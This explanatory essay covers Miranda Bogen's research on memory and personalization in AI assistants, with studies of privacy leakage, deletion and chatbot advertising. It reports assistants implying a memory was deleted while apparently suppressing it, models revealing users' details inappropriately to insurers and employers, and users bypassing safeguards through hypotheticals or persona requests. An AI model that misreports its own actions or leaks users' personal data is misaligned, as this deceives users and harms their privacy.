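# Miranda Bogen on personalization and memory in AI assistants

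## Bogen's work on personalization, and how assistants use personal data

Miranda Bogen is an AI policy researcher and the founding director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit in Washington, D.C. She came to CDT from Meta, where, according to an older IAPP profile, *Miranda Bogen*, she was policy manager for AI and machine learning and advised product and research teams on fairness. Before that, she studied machine learning and civil rights as a senior policy analyst at Upturn, a research and advocacy group. According to ITIF's *Miranda Bogen*, she co-authored research showing empirically that personalized advertising systems can discriminate, and a study of the role of AI in hiring. Her approach to chatbots draws on most of a decade of work on targeted advertising and on automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit.

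Bogen's central claim, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, is that when an assistant stores and reuses personal details, the risks come from the combination of the model and the data it can reach. Assistants are chatbots and agents that run on a general-purpose AI model and answer questions or do tasks for a user. Agents also take actions, such as making a booking. Developers and outside testers mostly examine the model alone or with its tools. Bogen argues that even competent testing of this kind can miss what happens once the same model has two years of someone's conversations to work from.

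That essay appeared in July 2025 as a guest post on Rising Tide, the newsletter of AI policy researcher Helen Toner. It drew on *It's (Getting) Personal*, a May 2025 brief that describes the techniques, which Bogen wrote with Princess Sampson, then a fellow at her lab. In January 2026, Bogen and Nathalie Maréchal published "Risky Business", a paper on how the search for revenue shapes choices at Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (CDT, 2026). That same month, Bogen and Ruchika Joshi published *What AI “remembers” about you is privacy’s next frontier* in MIT Technology Review, about agents that combine details from separate parts of a person's life. Later in 2026, Bogen launched her own newsletter with *Asking the right questions*, an essay on advertising in chatbots that draws on her time at Meta.

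### From the prompt to the profile

Sampson and Bogen define personalization as altering a system using information about individual users or groups of users. A user can start it by volunteering details to get a better answer, or the provider can start it by inferring preferences from behavior and adjusting the service behind the scenes.

A language model produces each response from its parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training, and from its context window, which holds the text it can take into account for that response. Nearly all the techniques the brief describes are ways of getting personal information into the context window.

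The simplest source of personal data is the user's own prompt. In the brief's example, a user asks for local restaurants and mentions living in Wicker Park, a neighborhood of Chicago, and the response lists places in or near Wicker Park. The model needs only what the user typed, which the user can see. Some developers block certain uses of such details, such as relying on a protected characteristic when someone asks about jobs or housing. Sampson and Bogen note that savvy users get around these blocks by posing a hypothetical or asking the chatbot to answer as some kind of professional.

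The brief leaves Wicker Park there, but the same fact is a good way to see how the other methods differ.

If the user then asks about brunch, the model has kept nothing from the first exchange, so the software around it sends the earlier messages again with the new one. In a long conversation, the software may instead send a summary or a few cached facts, such as names and dates. This is short-term conversation history. The user can scroll back to the original messages but usually can't see the summary. The mention of Wicker Park remains available until the conversation ends, unless it falls out of the context window or the summary omits it. In a new session, the user has to mention it again, though the provider may still hold the log of the first conversation for debugging or for training later models.

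A system prompt is text that the software adds to every conversation. Developers write a general one, and many now let each user add to it. Anthropic invites people to state preferences for Claude to consider, and Amazon's shopping tool Interests takes a description in ordinary language and keeps searching for matching products. A user who adds "I live in Wicker Park" can read or change that line at any time. The software stores the line with the account and adds it to later conversations, including those where it is irrelevant.

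Long-term memory is any information about a user that the provider stores outside the model and supplies to it in later conversations, so the user doesn't have to write it again. It can consist of whole transcripts, summaries, or single facts. Sampson and Bogen compare it to a filing cabinet, and short-term history to sticky notes. A saved memory is a single fact stored separately from the conversation it came from, such as "User lives in Wicker Park, Chicago." If the user asks for a dentist three weeks later without naming a place, the software adds the saved memory to the model's input, and the assistant suggests dentists in Wicker Park. The user may have asked the system to save the fact, or the system may have picked it out unprompted. How much users can see of what is saved varies by product. ChatGPT already had a screen for viewing and deleting saved memories when the brief came out.

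Years of conversation won't fit into a prompt the way a few saved facts will, so developers use retrieval, in which software looks up the stored documents or memories relevant to a question and adds only those to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The knowledge base it searches might hold a company's files, a shopper's purchase history or summaries of old chats. In one common design, the software turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A remark about Wicker Park from a conversation about rent can then resurface when the user asks where to eat on Friday, even though the two share no keyword, but it may not if other passages match better. The remark stays stored until someone deletes it, and unless the product displays its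 sources, the user can't tell which passages the software retrieved.

Unlike the other methods, user modeling doesn't require anyone to state a fact about the user. A user model is a profile of traits and preferences that carries over from session to session. Software infers it from behavior, much as advertising and recommendation systems do. For example, a user might never mention Wicker Park but ask about delays at Damen station on the Blue Line, bars on Milwaukee Avenue and street parking nearby. Separate AI models summarize such patterns, compare the user with other users and compress the result into a long string of numbers, which the assistant's model can receive alongside the prompt. The numbers may encode the neighborhood, mixed with a guess at the user's age or income, but there is no line reading "Wicker Park" for the user to correct. Sampson and Bogen say it can be hard to determine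 which characteristics such a profile has captured, let alone show them to users or let users control them.

Account settings are much cruder. They hold details such as language, date of birth and location, usually from a form that the user filled in and can reopen. If the location field is set to "Chicago", the assistant has the city in every session but not the neighborhood. Software may add these settings to the prompt, or it can apply them without involving the model, by filtering responses for a minor or by blocking staff outside the HR department from employee records.

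Fine-tuning, the last method in the brief, is the only one that changes the model. Developers train an existing model further on chosen examples, and what it learns is stored in its parameters. They mostly do this for an organization or for a field such as law or healthcare. Sampson and Bogen call it "conceivable" that a developer would fine-tune on one account's messages or transactions, perhaps on the person's own phone, but they do not describe it as normal practice. If a developer did, the detail about Wicker Park would persist in the parameters with no identifiable location, so the user could not read it and the developer would struggle to remove it.

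### Why most memory leaves the model unchanged

Despite the name, "memory" in most products does not mean that the model has learned something about the user. Every user gets the same model parameters. When two people ask the same question and get different answers because of who they are, the difference comes from what the software added to the input or how it filtered the output. This lets the provider use new facts about a customer immediately, without training and storing a separate model for each one.

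It also makes forgetting possible in principle. If the provider removes every copy of the fact about Wicker Park, the model has nothing left to draw on. (Copies tend to sit in several places, so deletion is harder than this makes it sound.)

This design makes Bogen's central claim much stronger. If personal data were stored in the model's parameters, testing the model would at least test the component that holds the data. Because the data is stored outside the model, testing the model alone leaves it out. This follows from the engineering, but how dangerous an assistant is when it has access to that data is a question for evidence.

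Stored data and the model are not completely separate, however. Providers also use conversations to train later models, and Sampson and Bogen warn that sensitive details can enter a model this way. OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the relevant setting is on, according to its current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*.

### The benefits that the brief grants

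Sampson and Bogen expect personalization to spare people from restating their circumstances, and they think it could matter most to those who cannot easily get individual support elsewhere. Their examples are explanations matched to a reader's fluency in English, plain language for a disabled user who requests it, and lessons adapted to students who might otherwise fall behind. They raise a similar worry about each example. A system that simplifies its language for someone, for instance, may also start to narrow the careers it suggests. In her essay, Bogen admits that life would be easier if AI models had her past work, calendars, texts and the contents of her fridge.

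*Dreaming* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a new memory system, gives a more mundane example. A user asks what to buy to get automatic flash metering for an underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic checklist and leaves the user to work out which products are compatible. With memory, it names a particular trigger for the user's camera, housing and flash. OpenAI chose the example, and the gains it reports in recalling facts, following preferences and keeping up to date come from its own tests. Still, memory is appealing because users don't have to keep repeating the same background.

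### What the main assistants store in late 2026

The brief described a field in which memory was fairly new. As of late 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI can all carry details from one conversation to the next without being told to. They differ in what they draw on and how much of it the user can read.

ChatGPT has moved furthest from storing single facts. OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024, and The Verge had reported that February that the feature would be on by default. ChatGPT saved these memories during conversations, usually when the user gave a strong cue, and they went out of date. ChatGPT could keep recommending dentists in Wicker Park to a user who had moved away. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which reviews past chats and compiles what seems useful. The June 2026 version also updates entries as time passes, so a planned trip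 to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. This is close to what the brief calls user modeling, except that OpenAI gives users a written summary they can read and correct.

According to OpenAI, the summary may omit parts of the user's profile that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that the page does not display individually. Those sources can include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. OpenAI also seems to have loosened its approach to sensitive information. In 2024 it said it had trained the system not to remember things like health information. It now warns on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

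Anthropic sets stricter limits on what its assistant remembers. According to its help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual plans, both free and paid. Claude saves individual topics during a conversation, and users can open, edit or delete each one in the settings. By default, it does not store topics such as health, religion, politics or ethnicity. Users can turn these on, but Claude does not store some information even on request, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. On paid plans, Claude can also use retrieval to search past conversations, and the search appears in the chat as it happens.

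In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that memory was off for each member of a business plan until that person turned it on. Memory is now on by default in most organizations created since October 31, 2026.

Gemini has two layers of personalization with different defaults. The first uses past chats. When Google brought this setting to Canada, it said the setting would be on by default, and in February 2026 it began extending it to free users everywhere except Europe, 9to5Google (2026) reported. The second layer, Personal Intelligence, retrieves from a much larger pool of data and can reach Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and saved data from Search and Maps. The user has to opt in and choose the apps. After that, personalization is on in every new chat unless the user turns it off for that chat, according to a Google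 help page from spring 2026. At that time, only adult subscribers in the United States could use Personal Intelligence.

Google added two controls to Gemini in November 2026. The first is a memory summary where users can see, edit and delete what Gemini has stored about them. It is officially available to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (2026) that it also worked on a free account abroad. The second, which Bonggolto described in *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline* (2026), lets users keep their chat history without sharing it for training.

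Meta AI saves details both on request and on its own, though users may have to ask explicitly for certain topics. A "Memory updated" notice appears after the message, and tapping it opens the list of saved details, which Meta shares across a person's linked accounts. Meta also personalizes responses with information outside this list, including the user's location, age and gender, and interests it infers from activity across its products, such as which ads the person views or interacts with. In the brief's terms, this is a user model, which Meta can start building long before the first chat. Meta refers users to a separate Privacy Center for an explanation of how it uses this information.

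## Privacy: mixed contexts, inferences and incomplete deletion

People bring the same assistant their work emails, blood-test results and household budgets. In her essay, Bogen asks what would stop it from drawing on all of that when someone wants career advice, or when that person's agent negotiates with a life insurer. Joshi and Bogen later added two cases, one in which a chat about a grocery list affects someone's health-insurance options and another in which a search for accessible restaurants affects a salary negotiation. All of these cases are hypothetical.

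### How a grocery list could affect health insurance

If a user asks for a week of low-sugar meals, the software might save "User avoids sugar" alongside notes about the user's job, rent and family. Most products add a fixed list of such notes to the start of every new conversation, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). When the user asks for a comparison of insurance plans months later, the model also receives the note about sugar and has to determine whether it is relevant. It might take the note as a sign of diabetes and rank the plans accordingly, or mention it in a message to an insurer, and the user might never find out why.

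Health details are easier to keep from an insurance tool in a conventional database, where they sit in a labeled field and a developer can write a rule that blocks the tool from reading it. Sampson and Bogen point out that assistants take in unstructured text, where no label marks "avoids sugar" as a health detail. Developers first have to build something that recognizes it as one.

Retrieval is of limited help because diet *is* relevant to health insurance. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) explains the problem using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. On this theory, information comes with the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, including who may receive it and on what conditions. A doctor may send a test result to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. So an assistant can breach a user's privacy by using a fact in an email to a colleague, even if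 the user turned on the memory feature and volunteered the fact.

Connecting an assistant to outside services spreads the data further. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to calendars, email, files and other programs. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* gives a hypothetical much like Bogen's, in which a user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. Later, while the user is applying for disability accommodations, the assistant draws on that request to recommend insurance coverage. An agent might also guess at an illness from a calendar entry and pass the guess to an unrelated service. One request can set off actions across dozens of services that the user never sees. Clearing the assistant's memory afterward doesn't delete data that other companies' systems have already received.

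### Documented cases of mixing

Real cases exist, though they are milder. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants and what happens to that information. One participant keeps a nutrition persona and a mental-health persona in Gemini. When they asked it, outside either persona, where to go for dinner with a friend, it replied that a suggestion didn't fit their diet.

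The same participant once told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there. Another participant, who was planning a trip, kept getting suggestions for the same wheelchair-taxi company, whatever they asked. A third does research for clients, and the assistant mistook a client's details for the participant's own and described them as working at organizations where they had never worked.

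These are mostly annoyances, and the participant with the bottle cap scrolls past the advice. The case closest to Bogen's salary example involves a participant who had written their disability into an assistant's standing instructions and was then quickly rejected for an internship at the company that makes the assistant. They wondered whether someone there had looked at their history, but had no evidence that anyone had.

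Seven of the 12 also welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their disability again. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common mixing is. But Google evidently expects some, since it warned in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* of "over-personalization", in which the model connects unrelated topics.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory test at Meta, came much closer to the insurance and salary cases. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, then asked models to write messages on these people's behalf to recipients such as employers, landlords, loan officers and insurance agents. Each message called for some details but not others. To decide which details belonged, the researchers had GPT-5 judge each one from the standpoint of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and counted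 only those on which all three agreed.

The score is the share of a person's details that the model revealed inappropriately at least once across all the tasks, with five attempts at each. It was 15% for GPT-4o, 25% for GPT-5, 44% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o did best partly because it shared few details overall, including less than half of those the recipients needed.

This worst-case measure rises with use. If a model has probability p of revealing a detail on each attempt, its probability of doing so at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 5% risk becomes about 23% after five attempts. Even with a single attempt at each task, the share of details GPT-5 had wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. That supports Bogen's emphasis on accumulation, since a test of one conversation would have found almost nothing.

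GPT-5 also made mistakes within a single subject. When writing to a financial aid office, it shared 82% of the financial details the office needed and 14% of the financial details the office didn't need. Keeping financial and health memories apart would not have prevented these mistakes.

In *PersistBench* (2026), Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues tested how models use memories when only the user reads the answers. In each of 200 cases, they gave 18 models a set of memories and a question from a different part of the user's life. A model failed a case if an irrelevant memory distorted at least one of three answers. The median failure rate was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen model. Memories about schooling most often distorted answers to questions about health.

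The researchers had searched for cases that make models fail, so the 53% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. When they shuffled the memories among the cases at random, failures fell by a factor of two to 12. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading developers have since released newer ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried retrieval with a strict threshold, so that the model received only memories very close in meaning to the question. Average leakage fell from 50% to zero, but the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%.

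Together, the two experiments support Bogen's claim that a model with one pool of memories will use some of them in the wrong context. Neither included a real insurer or employer, so her more serious examples, in which someone loses coverage or pay because of a leak, remain untested.

### What assistants store and infer without being asked

Mixing contexts starts with information the user chose to share, but an assistant's inferences can go beyond that. Sampson and Bogen warn that assistants may infer, or appear to infer, a user's emotional state, sexual orientation, health or disability, partly because people ask chatbots for help with these things. New America adds that an agent could learn that someone spends more impulsively when their calendar is overbooked. One blind participant interviewed by Taheri and colleagues doesn't recall telling ChatGPT that they are blind. The participant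 uses ChatGPT to process transcripts of media they create about blindness, and thinks it "picked up on it from all my content."

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic study of what ChatGPT had saved. Eighty people, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their ChatGPT records under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and donated them to the researchers. The records contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the 80 people.

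ChatGPT had created 96% of these memories without a request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", so they would have missed some that users phrased differently. The percentage would be much lower only if they had missed a great many.

The researchers found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of the memories. The Columbia Journalism Review called this sensitive data in *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), but the GDPR's definition is much broader and includes names. The law's stricter "special category", which covers matters such as health and religion, accounted for 7% of memories. But ChatGPT had saved health-related information about 35% of the participants, despite OpenAI's stated policy of not doing so unless the user asked. These figures are approximate because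 GPT-4o labeled the memories, and when two of the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, they agreed with it 74% of the time on average.

Dash and colleagues also found psychological information in 52% of the memories, though most of it was not especially intimate. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and 14% recorded an emotion. Some were very personal, such as one noting that the user had been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family.

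ChatGPT seems to have made up little of what was in these memories. The researchers report that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said, but that figure is the average share of words in a memory that also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. When they compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the average was 47%.

The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some memories got low ratings because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o didn't see. Others made small leaps, such as one that recorded that the user likes Nirvana after a request for "bands like Nirvana".

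In one of the logical inferences, a participant asked for cheap meals that would provide more energy, and ChatGPT saved a memory that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. As in the first half of Bogen's grocery list example, a question about food became a lasting note about someone's body.

The findings of Dash and colleagues strongly support Bogen's claim that personal details build up without the user asking. They offer weaker support for her warning about inference, because most of what ChatGPT saved was close to what people had told it. The researchers did not test how ChatGPT used the memories afterward. Their data cover only individual saved memories, not the summaries OpenAI now compiles from past chats or the user models other companies build from behavior.

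An assistant can also infer a sensitive fact from several harmless ones. A user might mention a Tuesday appointment at a clinic in one chat and ask in another what that clinic treats. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces MemJoin, a test that spreads such clues over several sessions and checks whether the assistant reveals the connection while doing an ordinary task that doesn't require it.

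### From preferences to stereotypes

Sampson and Bogen go further, writing that personalization will "almost certainly" reinforce stereotypes and lead to discrimination. They think the same adjustments they welcome could cause this harm. An assistant might suggest a narrower range of careers to someone less fluent in English, or steer students from low-income neighborhoods toward subjects and skills less likely to lead to a sustainable career. It might also treat a disabled user's request for plain language as evidence of limited ability when that user later looks for work.

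In the case of fluency and plain language, an assistant turns a preference about how to explain things into a belief about what the user can do. The user would have trouble noticing, because they don't see the jobs the assistant leaves out. Detecting this would require comparing what different users get.

There is some evidence that models treat people this way once they have the relevant detail. Taheri and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT penalized disability-related credentials when screening résumés. One of their own participants, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, asked ChatGPT which jobs would suit their access needs and was told, in effect, to get better at handling feedback. Long-term memory can't explain that answer, because the participant uses ChatGPT without an account to keep it from building up a picture of them.

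Memory could add the same detail to conversations where the user never brought it up. None of these memory studies compared the careers or school subjects that assistants suggest to different users, so their evidence doesn't justify "almost certainly."

Ignoring what the user has said can be just as bad. Five of the 12 participants had an assistant ignore a physical limitation they had told it about. One, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, told the assistant they didn't feel good, and it suggested they get up and take a walk.

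### Why deleting a memory may not delete the fact

A user who wants to delete something they shared may first have to find several copies. If the software saved "User avoids sugar" from a chat about meals, deleting that memory leaves the chat, which the software may search or summarize again. If the user deletes only the chat, the saved memory still goes into the next conversation. A summary of the chat is a third copy. Bogen notes that users might need to delete both the memory and the conversation behind it, then confirm that the memory is gone. Asking the assistant to forget may not be enough. MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025) reports that telling Grok, xAI's assistant, to "Forget" a chat did not delete the chat from the user's history.

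Bogen reported in July 2025 that her team had tested the deletion controls and found them unpredictable. Sometimes a system deleted a memory on request. At other times its first reply suggested that the memory was gone, but its answers to further questions indicated that it was suppressing the fact instead of deleting it.

This is a serious charge, but the essay gives readers little to check it with. It doesn't include a test protocol or say how many attempts the team made. One reader commented that they had tried and failed to reproduce the result in ChatGPT, and asked for the full transcript. CJR repeated the finding in April 2026, but it relied on Bogen's account and didn't run a new test.

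What the team saw could also have happened because the fact remained in the same conversation, or in an older chat that the assistant could search. A chatbot's account of its own storage is poor evidence, because models can produce a plausible explanation without access to the relevant facts. The result may well be right, but it is stronger evidence that the controls were confusing than of what remained on the company's servers.

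Bogen also cites Grok's system prompt, which instructed the model to "NEVER confirm" that it had changed, forgotten or declined to save a memory. She calls this an obvious band-aid for the difficulty of making an AI system forget. The instruction looks more reasonable alongside the surrounding lines, in a copy posted by phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*, which tell the model to explain how users can remove a chat themselves or turn memory off in the settings. If Grok could not delete anything itself, a confirmation would have been false, and Bogen objects to a false confirmation in her own test. The instruction does support her more basic point that asking in the chat is not a reliable way to delete something.

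In July 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported a stronger test of deletion in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They built their own memory system and planted random codes, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in old conversations. A model has practically no chance of guessing such a code, so if one appeared in an answer, it had come from memory. The researchers deleted the codes in several ways, then tried to get the models to reveal them.

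When the system kept summaries of key facts and the researchers deleted only the original text, the code was still recoverable in 21% of cases with Gemma 3 12B and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. With no deletion, the figures were 21% and 20%, so deleting the original had no measurable effect on the copy in the summary. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers rewrote the summary from the cleaned text, removed the affected summary, or blacked out the code in every copy.

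The deletion test is better evidence than Bogen's own test for her claim that users must delete each copy. It also suggests that full deletion is possible if the developer tracks the copies. But it used only 50 chat histories and no commercial assistant, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was suppressing memories in 2025.

In a larger experiment with 500 chat histories, Chen and colleagues measured how summarizing affects leakage. Storing key facts instead of full messages cut the share of codes they could extract from 73% to 29% with Gemma and from 70% to 28% with GPT-4o-mini. The systems' performance on questions that depended on the user's history fell by only about five percentage points.

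That apparently large gain in privacy, with little downside, was measured with a random code, which a summary is likely to drop. Facts that can be reworded survived almost untouched, with Gemma's recall of them going from 44% to 43%. "User has diabetes" is such a fact, as are the dietary and disability details in Bogen's examples, so summarizing would do little to protect them.

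## Manipulation: what companies gain from knowing the user

Bogen's argument about manipulation concerns uses of personal data that make money, and that companies therefore have a reason to keep improving. By contrast, nobody profits when an assistant applies someone's diet to dinner with a friend.

Bogen writes in *Asking the right questions* that subscriptions cover only a fraction of what the leading AI companies spend. Olson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* that OpenAI burned through about $8 billion in cash in 2025. Bogen expects the financial pressure to be greatest before a company goes public, even if it has an unusual corporate structure.

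Advertising is an obvious source of money, and advertisers pay most for intent, or signs that a person is about to do what the advertiser wants. Someone searching for a hotel in Barcelona shows more intent than someone leafing through a travel magazine. Someone who has planned the whole trip with a chatbot has also revealed their budget, their companions and what they'd like to do there. With memory, the company still has those details when the same person plans the next trip. In her guest essay, Bogen predicts that companies will use this knowledge to sell sponsored products, shift users toward favored political views or hold their attention longer.

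The claims about cost and intent are hard to dispute. The prediction about steering users is weaker, because a company that manipulates its users may lose them, and Bogen says ads will work only if they don't destroy trust. She also explains who would pay to sell a hotel room more clearly than who would pay to shift a political view. OpenAI does not currently allow political ads in ChatGPT.

CDT says "Risky Business", her paper with Maréchal, applies the argument to companies' decisions about product features, model development, safety, data collection and policy positions. According to CDT's *The India AI Impact Summit, New AI Developments, and More*, the paper argues that ad revenue rewards a company for maximizing both engagement and data collection. Those goals support each other because longer conversations produce more data, which makes the next ad more valuable. An analysis of incentives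 can explain why a company would be tempted, but it can't establish what the company did.

### From labeled ads to lead generation

Bogen expects advertising in assistants to develop in steps, much as she saw at Meta. At first, ads are labeled and sit apart from the answer. As more advertisers compete for space, the company has to decide which ad to show to whom. Meta did this by predicting an ad's "relevance", or how likely it was to produce the action the advertiser wanted. Since a platform can't easily tell what people find useful, it counts clicks, items added to carts and purchases, which an ad can produce without being good for the person who sees it. The platform then trains models to predict who else will respond, based on shared demographics, interests or behavior.

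Companies can also earn affiliate fees, taking a cut when a user buys something the assistant recommends. In theory, the assistant recommends whatever it would have recommended anyway. But if two hotels suit the user equally well and only one pays a commission, the company has an incentive to recommend that one.

The last step is lead generation, in which a platform prompts people to submit their details to businesses looking for customers. It is common in healthcare, legal services and higher education, and Bogen notes that lead generators are also known for peddling payday loans and for-profit universities. In her example, a student asks a chatbot how to afford college. The chatbot checks whether the student qualifies for loans, then offers to pass their information along so lenders can bid. Some of the bids come through lead generators working for high-interest lenders.

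This example is persuasive because the company doesn't have to break a promise. The student volunteers the information, so the company can still say that it never sells data to advertisers. It can also say that no ad influenced the answer. Memory would make the offer more effective, since an assistant that had stored the family's income or a rejected aid application could present the offer when the student was most likely to accept.

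Sampson and Bogen also expected subtler ad formats, including branded products in generated images, companies paying to be recommended over competitors, and kickbacks to agents for shopping at particular stores. They question the usual distinction between contextual ads, which match what is on the page, and behavioral ads, which match a person's record. A personalized assistant writes its answers partly from that record, so even an ad matched only to the conversation depends indirectly on the record.

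### Why subscriptions do not remove the incentive

Sampson and Bogen think it may be "overly optimistic" to expect companies to collect less data if they charge users instead, as many people first suggest. A company that depends on subscriptions has to persuade customers to renew every month, and it can do that by tailoring the product more closely to each person, which requires more data. They warn that in extreme cases the product could become addictive.

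Subscriptions change the incentive, though. No advertiser is paying to influence the user, and someone who chats for hours on a flat fee costs the company more than someone who gets a quick answer. The company still wants customers to depend on the product, but it has less reason to prolong each conversation.

Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude free of ads. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* predicts that this promise will not age well. Bogen's point about subscriptions applies even if Anthropic keeps it.

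### What companies have done so far

Meta was the first to act on the value of conversations. In October 2025, three months after Bogen's guest essay, it announced that from December it would use people's chats with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking may now see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use chats about subjects like health, religion or politics for ads, but the only way for users to opt out was to avoid the assistant. At launch, the policy did not cover the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

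OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, less than two years after its chief executive, Sam Altman, described them as a last resort. The ads appeared for adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised to label ads, separate them from answers and keep them from influencing those answers. Advertisers would receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and no ads would appear near discussions of health, mental health or politics.

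The same announcement confirms that OpenAI uses past chats to choose ads, along with the current topic and earlier responses to ads. OpenAI's explanation for users also lists memory. Users can stop OpenAI from using past chats and memory for ads, or avoid ads altogether by accepting fewer free messages.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned the day the test began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Hitzig does not object to all advertising. In an essay that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, Hitzig warns that ads built on the medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs people have confided to chatbots could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand.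 Hitzig's time at OpenAI makes the researcher a credible witness to the company's direction, but the essay, much like Bogen's warning, is about what ads could do.

OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. That is some evidence against a backlash but little evidence about manipulation, because people would not necessarily dismiss an ad that had influenced them.

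Since then, OpenAI has moved quickly through Bogen's sequence. The labeled ads were hardly a prediction, since OpenAI had announced them before she wrote her newsletter essay. The step of predicting who will respond is a better test of the sequence, and OpenAI reached it within six months. *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (AdNews, 2026) reports that by August, advertisers could pay for campaigns that favor the clicks most likely to lead to a purchase or another chosen action. In October, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) described a language model that interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation, and an auction for the ad space.

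OpenAI is introducing a tool that adjusts an ad's wording to fit the conversation, as Choi (2026) reported in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*. By the end of October, automatic changes to ads were on by default for advertisers, according to Southern (2026) in *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*.

Even earlier, in September 2025, OpenAI added checkout to ChatGPT and charged merchants a fee on completed purchases. It said the fee did not influence which products appeared.

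The closest thing to Bogen's last step is Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing with some US advertisers in September 2026. A user who clicks an ad can start a separate, labeled conversation with an agent that a business sponsors (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* reports that the tools for building these agents include custom forms for collecting leads. According to Choi, businesses can also follow up on leads from ChatGPT ads in HubSpot, a customer-management service.

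This is lead generation inside ChatGPT, but unlike in Bogen's college example, the user has clicked on an ad and can see that a business is sponsoring the conversation. Bogen's student is talking to the assistant they already trust, and that assistant makes the offer.

OpenAI's rules would block parts of her example and allow others. Its *Ad policies* allowed education ads during the initial rollout. In July the company clarified which financial advertisers it might approve, including some offering auto loans in the United States, according to *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*, a post by the marketing agency TechWyse. The ad policies define "personal vulnerability" to include serious financial hardship, and OpenAI says it keeps ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. But an ordinary question about paying for college might not count as either. Separately,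 OpenAI's *Commerce policies* ban the sale of consumer lead lists.

Sampson and Bogen's prediction about product placement has nearly come true. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a test of visual ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. The brief imagined branded products inside the image, whereas these ads are labeled and separate from it, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

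There is little evidence that these ads work unusually well. One of OpenAI's measurement partners reported that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per customer attributed to ChatGPT ads than its benchmark for paid search. That fits Bogen's claim about intent, but some of those customers might have signed up without seeing an ad. OpenAI and its partners are exploring experiments that compare geographic areas, which could give a better estimate of how many customers signed up because of an ad.

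In July, CleanTechnica's *AI Industry Red & Yellow Flags* (2026) cited an analyst's view that OpenAI was on course to miss its $2.5 billion ad revenue forecast for the year by 90%. In October, OpenAI said more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. A revenue shortfall would not necessarily reassure Bogen, because it would put OpenAI under more pressure to find ad formats that make money.

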